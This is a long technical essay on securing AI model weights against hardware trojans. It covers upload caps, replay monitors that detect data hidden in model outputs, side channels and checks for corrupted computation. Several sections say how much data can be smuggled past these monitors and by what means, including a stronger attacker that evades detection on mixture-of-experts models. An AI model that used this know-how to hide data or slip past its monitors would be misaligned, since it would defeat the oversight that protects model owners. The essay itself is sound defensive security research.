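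Using two accelerator suppliers side by side has the opposite effect, because each supplier's chips have to decrypt the weights they use, so a trojan in either brand is enough. In the earlier example with a shared foundry, an attacker would have trojans in both encryptors at most 3.2% of the time, but in at least one brand of accelerator 12.5% of the time.

The encryptors' chips also have to come from separate foundries. Curtiss-Wright's *Leveraging Secure Commercial Routing Technology to Protect Data-in-motion* reports that the NSA's programme originally required two vendors, but now lets one manufacturer supply both layers if it can show that their code and encryption are sufficiently independent. That is reasonable protection against software bugs, but it does little if both layers' chips come from the same foundry. Even separate foundries may not be enough. Thiergart and colleagues leave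 open whether several encryptors in series can secure a long-distance connection against the most capable states.

A builder might want a second layer of encryption inside the cluster, in case a trojan weakens the accelerator's own encryption so that a switch can read the traffic. The speed of the links makes this difficult. A Blackwell GPU can exchange 1.8 terabytes per second over NVLink, and Asad and Grunseid found that one processor core can encrypt at most about 13.9 gigabytes per second. Matching a single GPU would take about 130 cores, so the second layer would need specialised chips between each accelerator and its switch. Those chips would protect the data on the links, but a trojan in the accelerator could still read the weights before they reached the chips.

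## Limiting what can leave the cluster

Accelerators have to decrypt the weights to use them, so a builder should assume that a trojan in an accelerator can read them. A thief also has to get the weights out of the building, and the builder has more control over that step.

Data can leave through the network, for example in administrators' connections or software logs, or hidden in the ordinary answers the cluster sends to users. It can also leak as radio waves or small changes in the building's power draw, or someone can carry it out on a drive, circuit board or chip. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) adds two more routes, developers who copy a checkpoint to outside storage and backup services that keep their own copies. A trojan can't make people create these copies, but it can help a thief read them if it leaks the encryption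 key.

### Upload limits

An upload limit is a hard cap on how much data can leave the cluster in a given time. Ryan Greenblatt argued for one in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). Model weights are so large that a cap could make stealing them take years while still leaving room for text. A cap therefore protects weights better than it protects most digital secrets, such as emails and source code, which are small enough to leave quickly. The equipment that enforces the cap only has to count bits, so it works even if an attacker controls every machine inside the cluster.

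The time needed to steal a model is:

days = model size ÷ (compression × daily cap)

Under a cap of 1 gigabyte a day, an uncompressed 1-terabyte model would take 1,000 days to leave the cluster. According to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), attackers could shrink the weights 16- to 100-fold with little loss of quality. That would cut the time to between 10 and about 63 days.

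The evidence is better for the lower figure. A 1.5-billion-parameter model compressed 16-fold, by the paper's count, scored 54.9% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original. At about 28-fold the score fell to 48.4%. The case for 100-fold rests on a 70-billion-parameter model whose compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals, but nobody tested that model on any task. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also considers about one bit per parameter feasible, but it relies on earlier work by two of the same researchers.

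These ratios assume that each original weight takes 16 bits. If the terabyte is a trillion parameters at 8 bits each, compressing them to one bit each leaves 125 gigabytes, and the theft takes 125 days instead of 63. A cautious builder should still plan for 100-fold compression, because nobody can take back stolen weights. To protect a 1-terabyte model for a year at that ratio, the cap would have to be about 27 megabytes a day.

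The cap also has to cover every site that holds the model. A foundry-level attacker may have trojans at all of them, and each could send out a different part of the model.

| Arrangement | Uncompressed | 16-fold | 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site, 1 GB a day | 1,000 days | 63 days | 10 days |
| Five sites, 1 GB a day each | 200 days | 13 days | 2 days |
| One site, 100 MB a day | 10,000 days | 625 days | 100 days |

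Brown and colleagues also tried changing the weights to make them harder to steal. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. They also tested Redwood Research's suggestion to keep rearranging the weights so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. A thief could easily undo this for a single layer, though rebuilding a whole model seemed much harder.

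Hidden marks in the weights did better. They record where and when a copy was made, and adding them to a layer takes a tenth of a second. They survived further training, though the team did not test deliberate attempts to remove them. The marks don't prevent theft, but if each site used a different one, the owner could identify which cluster the weights leaked from, and so which chips to examine.

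### Upload limits in practice

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the rate of outgoing traffic. If unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is stealing model weights, its security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that stealing the weights before being noticed would be very difficult. It also found that introducing the limits forced it to learn how data left its systems.

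Anthropic's security measures at the time mainly targeted sophisticated non-state attackers, but an attacker with access to a foundry could well be a state. A trojan might also send data slowly enough to look normal. The cap therefore has to work even when nobody notices the theft.

Control SC-7(10) in the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires hardware to limit the outbound flow from each enclave, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. The control assumes that the model is substantially larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, and the draft calls for other controls where this is false. The draft leaves the size of the cap as an open question.

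The equipment can be simple. A gigabyte a day is about 93 kilobits per second, and an old-fashioned serial cable running at 115,200 bits per second carries almost exactly that much data. Redwood Research suggests using cables that physically can't go much faster, and splitting the light in outgoing fibres so that several unrelated devices can count the data. Some could come from a different manufacturing process, in case the usual one has been compromised. The devices could have no network connection and show their totals on attached screens.

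Incoming data needs no such cap, so training data and software can arrive over fast one-way links.

### Whether the answers fit under the cap

A cap is useful only if the cluster's legitimate output fits under it. At six bytes per word, 1 gigabyte holds about 170 million words. This is plenty for a research team, but OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, according to Sam Altman. As plain text, that is 600 gigabytes a day, so a service of that size sends out as much data as a 1-terabyte model contains every 40 hours.

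Redwood Research proposes compressing the answers using a weaker model whose theft the company could tolerate. Copies of this model run inside and outside the cluster. The cluster sends only the information needed to correct the weaker model's predictions, and the outside copy uses it to reconstruct the full answer. In a small experiment, this took less than 1 bit per token. Greenblatt hoped for 0.1 bits but thought this unlikely without further measures, such as training the strong model to give more predictable answers.

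At 1 bit per token, 100 billion words take up about 17 gigabytes. With a cap of 17 gigabytes a day, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take 60 days uncompressed, under four days at 16-fold compression and about 14 hours at 100-fold. A cap alone therefore can't protect a 1-terabyte model that serves the public on that scale.

Greenblatt argued that a developer's largest model should generate roughly as many tokens as it has parameters, because a company that used a model far more than it had trained it would usually have done better to train a larger one. His example was a future model of 100 terabytes that writes a short book for every person on Earth, or 800 trillion tokens. The books would take up 10 terabytes at 0.1 bits per token, a tenth of the model's size, but 100 terabytes at 1 bit per token, as much as the model itself. He also assumed milder compression of the weights than Brown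 and colleagues later reported, so the margin between the size of the text and the size of the weights may be smaller than he thought.

Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, gave limits on outgoing data a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to physically attack the building, and a 60% chance of at least being a useful line of defense. The 60% seems reasonable for public services. The 25% looks too low for clusters that only do internal research, because researchers can work on machines beside the cluster that have their own data limit, so most of their data never has to leave the site.

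The cluster can also reduce its output by keeping a model's intermediate reasoning inside, or by writing several answers and sending out only the best. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests that the most capable models should communicate only by answering a weaker model's questions, under a strict limit on bits, while the weaker model writes the text that users see. If ten yes-or-no answers were enough for each request, a cap of 1 gigabyte a day would cover 800 million requests.

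Images and video are much harder to fit within a limit on outgoing data. Brown and colleagues estimated how long stealing a model's weights would take if the attacker could receive data only through ordinary customer accounts. They assumed a 1.8-trillion-parameter model compressed 32-fold, 200,000 accounts under the attacker's control, and hidden data in a tenth of the output. The theft would then take about 190 days if each account received ten pages of text a day. Adding one image a day cuts this to four days, and adding half an hour each of audio and video cuts it to seven minutes. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, but they are a strong reason to generate images and video on separate machines that never hold the main model's weights.

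### Checking the answers

A compromised server could hide data in answers that look normal. A cap limits the total volume of answers, and output checks limit how much an attacker can hide in them.

Rinberg and colleagues designed a check that reruns prompts on a trusted server. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If a gateway records the prompt, the seed and the answer, the trusted server can rerun the prompt with the same seed and should choose the same tokens. If the original server altered its answer to carry hidden data, the two answers will differ.

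Checking an answer is faster than generating one, because the trusted server can process the finished text in one pass instead of writing it token by token. By one estimate, throughput is typically three to five times higher. The server also doesn't have to check every answer. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, about 460 random checks give a 99% chance of including at least one, as long as the attacker can't predict which answers will be checked.

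The main difficulty is that uncompromised servers don't reproduce their answers exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total depends slightly on the order of addition, which can change with the number of requests a server is handling. When two tokens are almost tied, this small difference can change which one the model picks. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, and about 5% of the points in the resulting text had more than one continuation. With a Llama model on their own machines, only 0.2% did.

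An attacker can hide data among these legitimate differences. The team calculated an upper limit on the hidden data by counting how many different tokens the check would accept at each point. They tested four models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, the check left less than 0.5% of the output's capacity available for hidden data while flagging fewer than 1% of legitimate tokens. Stealing a terabyte would then take over 200 days instead of about one.

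This result holds only if the gateway logs every answer correctly, the attacker does not control the seeds, and no data can leave by another route, such as the timing of messages. The checking server must also be uncompromised, which is a problem if it contains the same chips.

### How quickly the checks raise an alarm

Rinberg and colleagues scored individual tokens but left open how many suspicious tokens should raise an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) built a monitor that adds up weak evidence over many responses. It gives the most weight to differences where the model clearly favored one token, because rounding rarely explains those.

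The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each response by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

Here *A* is 1 if the response contains a suspicious difference and 0 otherwise, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest responses contain one, and λ, which is chosen based on earlier responses, controls how strongly the monitor reacts. If *q* is 10%, for example, the strongest setting of λ multiplies the score by 5.5 after a suspicious response and halves it after a clean one. The full monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different threshold for what counts as suspicious.

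If the server is honest, the score doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. The team set the alarm at that level and allowed another 0.5% for the chance that *q* was too low. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. A 1% error rate per response, by contrast, would produce constant false alarms in a busy service.

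The team tested two kinds of attacker on four models. The weaker one doesn't know the random numbers the seed produces, and the stronger one does. Each test ran the monitor on 1,000 simulated sequences of 250 responses.

| Model | Honest tokens that differ on replay | Honest responses with a difference | Weaker attacker: median responses before alarm | Stronger attacker at the highest rate tested: sequences caught |
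|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41.2% | 6 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87.2% | 10 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79.2% | 9 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 74.8% | 14 | 0% |

The monitor detected the weaker attacker every time and raised no false alarms. The stronger attacker often evaded detection on the two models with the most replay noise. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it leaked 0.0304 bits per token in all 1,000 sequences without being detected.

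Both noisy models are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. A small rounding difference might send a token to a different part, which would enlarge the difference, but four models are too few to establish this. If it's true, the same problem could affect many other large models, because they have this design.

The team also tested a simple rule that raised an alarm at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' scores classed as dangerous. It flagged nearly every honest sequence and missed the weaker attacker entirely. Rinberg and colleagues did not propose this rule, so the result shows only that a good token score also needs a good alarm policy.

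A builder can help the monitor in three ways. First, the builder can keep the seed away from the accelerators and have a separate trusted processor make the final choice of each token, which would limit a trojan in an accelerator to the weaker attacker's position. Second, the builder can use software that always adds numbers in the same order, which would reduce the honest differences that provide cover. Third, the builder can withhold the model's probabilities for alternative tokens, which the attackers in these tests needed to recover the hidden data. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that some commercial services already do this, but that a slower attack could work without the probabilities.

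### What a few hundredths of a bit can carry

Leaking a 1-terabyte model at 0.03 bits per token would take about 270 trillion tokens. Even if an attacker could use every answer from a service that generates 100 billion words a day, the theft would take about 2,000 days. Compressing the model 16-fold would cut that to 125 days, and compressing it 100-fold would cut it to 20 days.

Combining the check with a cap of one gigabyte a day gives much better protection. A gigabyte of plain text holds about 250 million tokens, which at this rate could hide just under a megabyte. Stealing the terabyte would take about 2,900 years, or 29 years if it were compressed 100-fold. Compressing the answers weakens this protection because more tokens fit under the cap. At 1 bit per token, the cap allows 8 billion tokens a day, and stealing the compressed terabyte would take 11 months instead of 29 years.

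Neither measure protects small secrets. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key takes only about 8,500 tokens, or about 30 responses of average length in the test on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Over the full 250 responses, the attacker that the monitor missed could have leaked eight such keys.

A leaked key can expose the whole model if the thief also has an encrypted copy of the weights. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a stolen backup. The thief could also get a copy from the encrypted drives that Thiergart and colleagues require for large transfers, or by recording encrypted traffic between sites. Changing the key later doesn't protect a copy the thief already has.

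The keys to backups and transport drives shouldn't pass through accelerators. A separate device can hold them and decrypt the data, then re-encrypt it with a short-lived key that works only inside the cluster. A trojan could still leak the short-lived key, but that key would be of little use to anyone who couldn't also record the traffic inside the building.

Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, and these secrets, like keys, can be small. A 10,000-word description of a new training method takes up about 60 kilobytes, so it could leave the cluster in about five seconds under a cap of 1 gigabyte a day. But a simple trojan would have trouble recognising such a document among the other data passing through a chip, whereas a key is often stored in a known place.

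### Radio waves and power lines

Data can also leave without using the network. Electronic circuits give off radio waves, and a trojan could vary them to send data. Thiergart and colleagues want the building to block radio signals and to have its own power conditioning, so that nobody can learn what the computers are doing by measuring the power supply. They would also ban wireless devices, which could pick up a signal inside the building and pass it on.

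They also require shielded racks for systems that process protected models. The racks must weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, so only one ten-billionth of the power gets through. The draft leaves open whether every rack needs the full 100 decibels.

By a rough calculation, 100 decibels of shielding would physically limit a trojan's radio transmissions to about 200 bits per second. This assumes that the trojan radiates a milliwatt at 1 gigahertz, which is generous for a circuit without a proper antenna, and that the thief has an ideal receiver with a simple antenna 10 metres away. At that rate, a terabyte would take more than 1,200 years to send, or 12 years with 100-fold compression, but a 256-bit key would take less than two seconds. The building's own shielding would lower the rate further, and a better antenna would raise it.

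Slow changes in power draw fall below the frequency range the racks cover, so the builder has to rely on power conditioning to hide them. Even at 1,000 bits per second, a terabyte would take about 250 years to leak this way. Keys are again at more risk, because the always-on trojan of about 100 gates mentioned earlier leaks them through a chip's power consumption.

The timing of network messages can also leak data, because a cap limits how much data the messages contain but not when they are sent. If a cluster sends a million messages a day and an attacker can signal five bits with the timing of each, the attacker can leak about 600 kilobytes a day. This is a negligible fraction of a large model but enough for thousands of keys. As with traffic inside the cluster, sending fixed-size messages at a constant rate would close most of this channel, though users would wait slightly longer for answers.

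### Hardware that leaves the building

Limits on network traffic don't stop someone from carrying data out on a drive. Redwood Research describes a data centre with one entrance, where guards search and scan everyone who leaves, staff work in groups that watch one another, and no equipment ever comes out. The ban on removing equipment would be the hardest rule for operators of large clusters to follow, because parts break constantly and operators normally return them for repair or sell them when they're old.

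Storage drives are the most obvious risk, since a single drive can hold an entire model. Encryption protects them as long as the key never leaks, but physically destroying them is safer.

Accelerators are less risky because their main memory loses its contents when it loses power. But their boards also contain storage for firmware and error records, which a trojan might be able to use. If each board had 32 megabytes to spare, a 1-terabyte model compressed 16-fold would fit on about 2,000 boards, and one compressed 100-fold on about 300. A cluster that replaced 3% of its 100,000 accelerators each year would send out 3,000 boards a year. If the boards went back to a manufacturer where the attacker had access, the attacker would get the weights through ordinary warranty repairs.

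This attack would be difficult, because the trojan would have to put different pieces of the model on different boards, and many of the pieces would soon be out of date. Preventing it would also cost little compared with the value of the weights. The operator can remove and destroy the storage chips before a board leaves, or destroy the whole board and give up the warranty or resale value. The operator could also keep old boards on site until the models they ran are no longer worth stealing, and use them as the reserve in case of a kill-switch attack.

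The draft by Thiergart and colleagues includes no control for disposing of chips. It covers only measures that take years to prepare and leaves many ordinary ones to existing government standards. Those standards were written mainly for devices known to store secrets, so an operator should apply them to accelerators, network cards and switches as well as drives.

### How a trojan compares with a software intruder

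Most research on stealing weights assumes an intruder who controls the server's software and can look around, write new programs and change plans when something fails. A trojan is limited to the circuits built into the chip at the foundry, often before anyone had designed the model it is meant to steal.

This makes several steps harder for a trojan. It has to recognise weights among the other numbers in memory, although their format and location change with the software. Thousands of chips may each hold part of the model, and their trojans have to avoid repeatedly sending the same part. Compressing the weights needs more computation and storage than a small hidden circuit has, and Brown and colleagues point out that this work might expose even a software intruder. A trojan acting alone would therefore probably need closer to the uncompressed time, which is 1,000 days rather than 10 in the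 1-terabyte example.

Hiding data in answers is also harder for a trojan. It would have to change the right numbers at the right moment to affect the choice of a token, in a way that someone outside could decode. A trojan in a network card could send data more directly, but with link encryption it would have access only to encrypted weights unless a trojan in an accelerator helped it.

A trojan has one advantage over the intruder in these studies, which is that it is present from the first day. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues calibrate their monitor when they know the server is honest. If a trojan is already leaking data during calibration, the monitor will treat the leak as normal noise. The builder could calibrate with chips from another foundry, but honest noise varies with the hardware and software, so the calibration might not carry over exactly.

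A trojan can also let a software intruder in. The one that Yang and colleagues built gave an ordinary program operating-system privileges, and a similar trojan in a host processor could give an outsider control of a server. That person could then compress the weights and adapt the attack. The builder should therefore assume a software intruder when setting the upload limit, even if the only concern is a compromised foundry.

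## Detecting corrupted results

An upload limit doesn't stop corrupted results, because a wrong answer takes up no more bandwidth than a right one. The chip also keeps running, so the operator sees no outage. Finding the error requires comparing the result with what an uncompromised chip would have produced. Authenticated links already expose changes made by network chips, so the remaining threat is wrong arithmetic inside the accelerators.

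### Four kinds of corruption

There is no way to predict which calculations random errors will affect. One wrong number among billions usually has little effect on a model, but an error can occasionally crash a job or sharply raise the training loss, which measures the model's prediction errors.

Accuracy falls gradually when circuits slow down with age and no longer finish every calculation in time. The operator sees the model get slightly worse each month and may blame the software or the data.

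Wrong answers on chosen inputs are harder to notice. The chip works correctly until an input contains the attacker's pattern, and ordinary benchmarks don't contain it, so the model's scores stay normal.

Errors during training change the model's weights, so their effects can persist after the accelerators are replaced or the model moves to other hardware.

### What researchers have demonstrated

Published trojans for AI chips cover the middle two kinds. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, ACSAC 2024) demonstrated a trojan in a commercial accelerator design running on a programmable chip. The trojan replaced 30 of a traffic-sign model's parameters as they entered the accelerator. The model then classified stop signs carrying a small pattern as right-of-way signs 78% of the time, while its accuracy on normal images stayed at about 94%, the same as for the unaltered model on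 that hardware. The attacker had to obtain the model and load the parameter changes into the chip after delivery.

*HAMLOCK*, from October 2025, splits the attack between the chip and the model. On its own, the altered model classified almost every marked image correctly. With the trojan active, it put 93% to 100% of them in the attacker's chosen category. The team estimated the trojan's size and power with design software for a 45-nanometre process, without making a chip. It tested only image classifiers and excluded GPUs. The attacker also needs access to the model's weights, which it wouldn't have if the AI company never gave them to the chip maker. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, expects the method to extend to language models, according to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*.

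*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, March 2026) describes an attack that makes multipliers wear out early. The outputs are correct at first because manufacturers allow some spare time in each clock cycle for ageing. Once wear slows the multipliers enough to use up this margin, errors spread. In one simulation with 16-bit multipliers, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 86% to 56% over four years.

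| Study | Tested on | Effect | Hardware overhead | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnecke and colleagues | A programmable chip | Wrong answer for 78% of marked stop signs | 0.24% more circuitry, no lost speed | The attacker must reach the chip again after delivery |
| *HAMLOCK* | Simulation | Wrong answer for 93% to 100% of marked images | At most 0.1% more area and 3.4% more power | The attacker must also change the model |
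| Heidary and Joardar | Simulation | Average accuracy loss after four years of 51% for image networks and 14% for transformers | Virtually none | Nobody has aged a real chip this way |

None of the three involved a large language model or a manufactured accelerator, so they don't show that an attacker could make a data-centre GPU give a chosen wrong answer in a trillion-parameter model. They do show that a very small change to a chip can be enough to corrupt results, so a builder can't rely on noticing extra area or power.

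### Accidental errors as cover

Chips without trojans also produce wrong results. When the hardware doesn't report the error, engineers call it silent data corruption. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that silent corruption caused six of the 419 interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training run, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini.

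The most detailed recent figures come from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an error detector that monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training there and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three incidents caused a visible failure, so the other 15 would probably have gone unnoticed without the detector. The rate was one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about 1.2 a day in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. If 10,000 GPUs had done all the work, 13 faulty ones would be 1.3 per thousand, close to Meta's rate.

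Testing chips before use removes only some of these faults. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and found that a quarter of the faults appeared before deployment and another 40% around a year later. In ByteDance's experience, standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective devices. When the team replayed the workload that had exposed a fault, some GPUs failed every time and others failed about once in 100 million replays.

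An operator who finds a wrong result therefore has good reason to blame a defective chip and replace it. At Lei and colleagues' rate, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have about 37 accidental incidents a month, give or take about six by chance, so one extra error a month from a trojan would not stand out.

The pattern of errors is more informative than their number. An accidental defect affects a single chip and often causes errors only intermittently. When Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on a faulty GPU, only one run went wrong. A trojan in the chip's design is present in every copy. After any confirmed error, the operator should therefore rerun the same calculation on several other chips of the same design. If they all return the same wrong answer, the cause is something they share, such as a design mistake, a software bug or a trojan. If they don't, the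 original chip is probably defective, although a trojan that triggers at random times would look the same.

### Repeating the work on an identical chip

Zheng and colleagues find faulty GPUs by comparing identical ones. When training behaves strangely, their system gives two halves of the cluster the same data and compares short fingerprints of the results. This requires deterministic software, which performs operations in the same order every time. Two healthy GPUs then produce identical bits, so any difference suggests a fault. Deterministic training changed the time per step by at most 0.01%, and computing the fingerprints added about 3% while the test ran. The system has dealt with 40 incidents.

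Comparing fingerprints of two chips' results works well against accidents but poorly against a trojan in the chip's design, because both chips receive the same trigger and the fingerprints of their wrong answers match. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) states that its repeat check assumes a fault won't affect both runs identically. That assumption is reasonable for the stray electrical errors the check was designed to catch, but not for a trojan.

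Comparing results from identical chips can still help when the chips are in different states. Staggered restarts leave hidden timers at different counts, so a trojan may trigger on one chip before another. In Warnecke and colleagues' scenario, the attacker has to load each chip separately and may not have reached the one used for comparison.

The builder can also compare chips of different ages. If a few accelerators from each delivery are kept switched off most of the time, they will wear much less than the rest and can serve as a reference for detecting errors that develop gradually. A simpler test is to repeat the calculation on the same chip at a lower clock speed. This gives slow circuits more time to finish, so an error that disappears was probably due to ageing. Running the whole fleet more slowly would also restore correct results for a while, but would reduce its computing power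 somewhat.

The builder can also rearrange a model's parameters. Warnecke and colleagues note that this would stop their trojan from finding where to insert its changes, but would not reveal that it was there. Running the same input twice, first with the usual arrangement and then with a shuffled one, could also reveal it. The trojan would alter only the first run, so the two answers would disagree. This wouldn't expose a trojan whose trigger still works after shuffling.

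### Repeating it on another supplier's chip

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that a new computer with an Intel Pentium processor gave different results from his older machines. The Pentium had a design mistake that affected about one in nine billion random divisions. The comparison exposed the error because the older processors did not share the design. A second Pentium with the flaw would have returned the same wrong answer.

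Cross-supplier checks apply the same idea to trojans, but AI arithmetic makes the comparison less exact. As with replayed answers, rounding makes the result depend on the order of addition. Two suppliers' chips split up a large sum in different ways, so their answers can differ without either being wrong. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding the two ones together first gives 258. Accelerators usually keep their running totals in a more precise format, which reduces the differences but doesn't remove them.

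The builder therefore has to set a tolerance for small differences. For generated text, it is better to give the second chip the first chip's text and compare the probabilities at each token, as in the replay checks for hidden data, than to compare the final wording, which sometimes differs even between honest chips. Those replay checks found mismatches on up to 1.75% of honest tokens, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of a trojan. A trojan should be easier to detect if it forces an answer that would otherwise have a very low probability.

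Comparing models after training works even less well. Ma and colleagues trained the same model on healthy machines and on 15 machines that had failed tests for silent corruption. On most of the faulty machines, the weights drifted away from the healthy machines' weights at similar rates, although some machines made far more errors than others. They concluded that an error mainly pushes training onto a different path, and that following this path then moves the weights further away. Benign rounding differences between two suppliers' chips would probably have the same effect, so different final weights are not evidence of a trojan.

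The builder should compare single steps instead. Chips from both suppliers calculate the gradients once from the same weights and data, and the builder uses the second result only for comparison. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the worst machine's gradients were off by 5.1% of their true size, but the error on 12 of the 15 machines never exceeded 2%. A useful threshold would have to be below 2%, and the builder would first need to measure how much uncorrupted gradients from the two suppliers' chips differ.

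Ma and colleagues suggest a way to do this with relatively little extra computation. Large training jobs run many replicas of the model in parallel, each on its own share of the data. An extra replica can repeat the work of one of the others, switching to a different one at each step. With 64 replicas, this adds about 1.6% to the computation and rechecks each replica once every 64 steps on average. Ma and colleagues proposed the method for accidental faults. To detect a trojan, the extra replica should run on another supplier's chips, and the replica it rechecks should be picked at random.

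However, the second supplier's chips then have to read the weights, which raises the risk of exfiltration, as in any mixed fleet. A builder with an upload limit can accept this risk more easily.

A slower alternative is to rerun the computation on an ordinary CPU. For some models, such as the traffic-sign model, which run with whole numbers, the CPU can reproduce the accelerator's answer exactly, because whole-number sums come out the same in any order unless they overflow. Warnecke and colleagues name comparison with a software run as the way to detect their backdoor, though it may take many comparisons before the pattern happens to appear.

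### Freivalds' check

Checking a result by repeating the calculation takes as much computation as producing it. For matrix multiplication, a method that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s takes much less.

Suppose an accelerator receives two matrices, *A* and *B*, and returns *C*, which should be their product. An honest checker does the following:

1. It picks a random list of zeros and ones, *r*, with one entry for each column of *B*.
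2. It multiplies *B* by *r*, which gives a single column of numbers, *Br*.
3. It multiplies *A* by that column to get *A*(*Br*).
4. It multiplies the accelerator's answer by the same list to get *Cr*.
5. It compares the two columns. If *C* is correct, they are equal.

For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a trojan changes the 50 to 51 in the returned matrix *C*. If *r* is (0, 1), then *A*(*Br*) is (22, 50) and *Cr* is (22, 51), which exposes the error. If *r* is (1, 0), both *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* are (19, 43), and the error goes undetected.

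The chance of missing an error is never more than one half. To see why, take any row of *C* that contains a wrong entry, and fix every entry of *r* except the one that multiplies it. Changing that last entry from zero to one changes the difference between the two columns, so the difference can't be zero both times. Each repetition with a new *r* halves the risk again, so after *k* rounds a wrong product passes with a probability of at most

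(1/2)ᵏ

Twenty rounds bring this below one in a million.

Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about 2*n*³ operations. One round of the check multiplies a matrix by a column three times, which takes about 6*n*² operations, or 3/*n* as many as the product. For matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, one round takes about 0.04% as many operations as the product, and 20 rounds take about 0.7%.

Moving the data is more demanding than the arithmetic. At two bytes per number, the three matrices take up about 400 megabytes. An accelerator that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second finishes this product in 1.1 milliseconds, so a separate checker would have to read about 370 gigabytes per second to keep up. Checking 1% of products would need a much more practical 3.7 gigabytes per second for each accelerator.

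The random list has to stay secret until the accelerator has committed to its answer. Lei and colleagues use a related check with a fixed list of ones, which adds up each row. This works for accidental errors because they rarely cancel out, but a trojan could add 5 to one entry and subtract 5 from another in the same row without changing the total.

The checker also needs its own copy of the inputs, including the weights. In Warnecke and colleagues' attack, the accelerator multiplies correctly but uses altered weights. A checker that got the weights from the accelerator would accept the result. Using the owner's copy instead would reveal that the product is wrong.

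### The tolerance that rounding forces

The two columns must match exactly if they contain whole numbers. Floating-point numbers almost never match exactly, even on a chip without a trojan, so the checker has to allow some difference.

Suppose the entries of *C* have a typical size of 1 and the accelerator rounds each one to bfloat16. Each rounding error is usually around 0.002. A random list selects about 4,096 of the 8,192 entries in a row, and their errors partly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.1. Because each check compares 8,192 rows, the threshold must be roughly six times that total to avoid frequent false alarms. With that threshold, the checker would accept a change of about 0.6 in a single entry, more than half its typical size.

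Real systems have the same difficulty. Ma and colleagues found that a checksum of this kind could not reliably detect the errors on their faulty machines. Lei and colleagues got much better results by summing each row inside the chip, before the 32-bit running totals were rounded. Their check caught nearly all injected errors as large as the usual rounding difference. When the rows were summed after rounding, errors had to be about 10,000 times larger to be caught as often. Checking every multiplication slowed training by at most 2.6%, and ByteDance reduced the average slowdown to 0.86% by checking only a sample.

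But these precise totals exist only inside the suspect chip, and an accelerator with a trojan could report a total that matches its wrong answer. An outside checker has to work with the rounded output or have the accelerator return the 32-bit numbers, which doubles the data to move.

Even a loose tolerance should catch the *HAMLOCK* attack if the checker sees the model's final scores as they leave the chip, because the attack pushes one score far above the rest. Small, steady errors in a training run could stay within the tolerance. The checker can look for those by averaging the differences over many checks, since ordinary rounding errors tend to cancel out and leave behind any error that is always in the same direction.

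Freivalds' method also covers only multiplication, but errors can occur in a model's other steps. In Lei and colleagues' deployment, other methods found only one faulty GPU that the detector had missed, and it had failed in a part of the model that the detector didn't cover. The steps other than multiplication take little arithmetic, so the checker can recalculate them in full.

### What sampling catches

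Checking everything is usually too expensive, so most systems check a random sample. If the builder checks a share *s* of all operations and the trojan corrupts *n* of them, the formula for inspecting a batch of chips also gives the chance of catching at least one error:

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

This assumes that a check always recognises an error. At a sampling rate of 1%, the chance reaches 99% only after 459 corrupted operations.

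| Share checked | Chance of catching one error | Chance of catching at least one of ten | Errors before a 99% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 4,603 |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 459 |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 44 |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 7 |

The less reliable a check is, the more errors must occur before it is likely to catch one. One round of Freivalds' check can miss half of the errors, which raises the number needed from 459 to 919. Extra rounds take little computation, so they are worth running on each sampled product.

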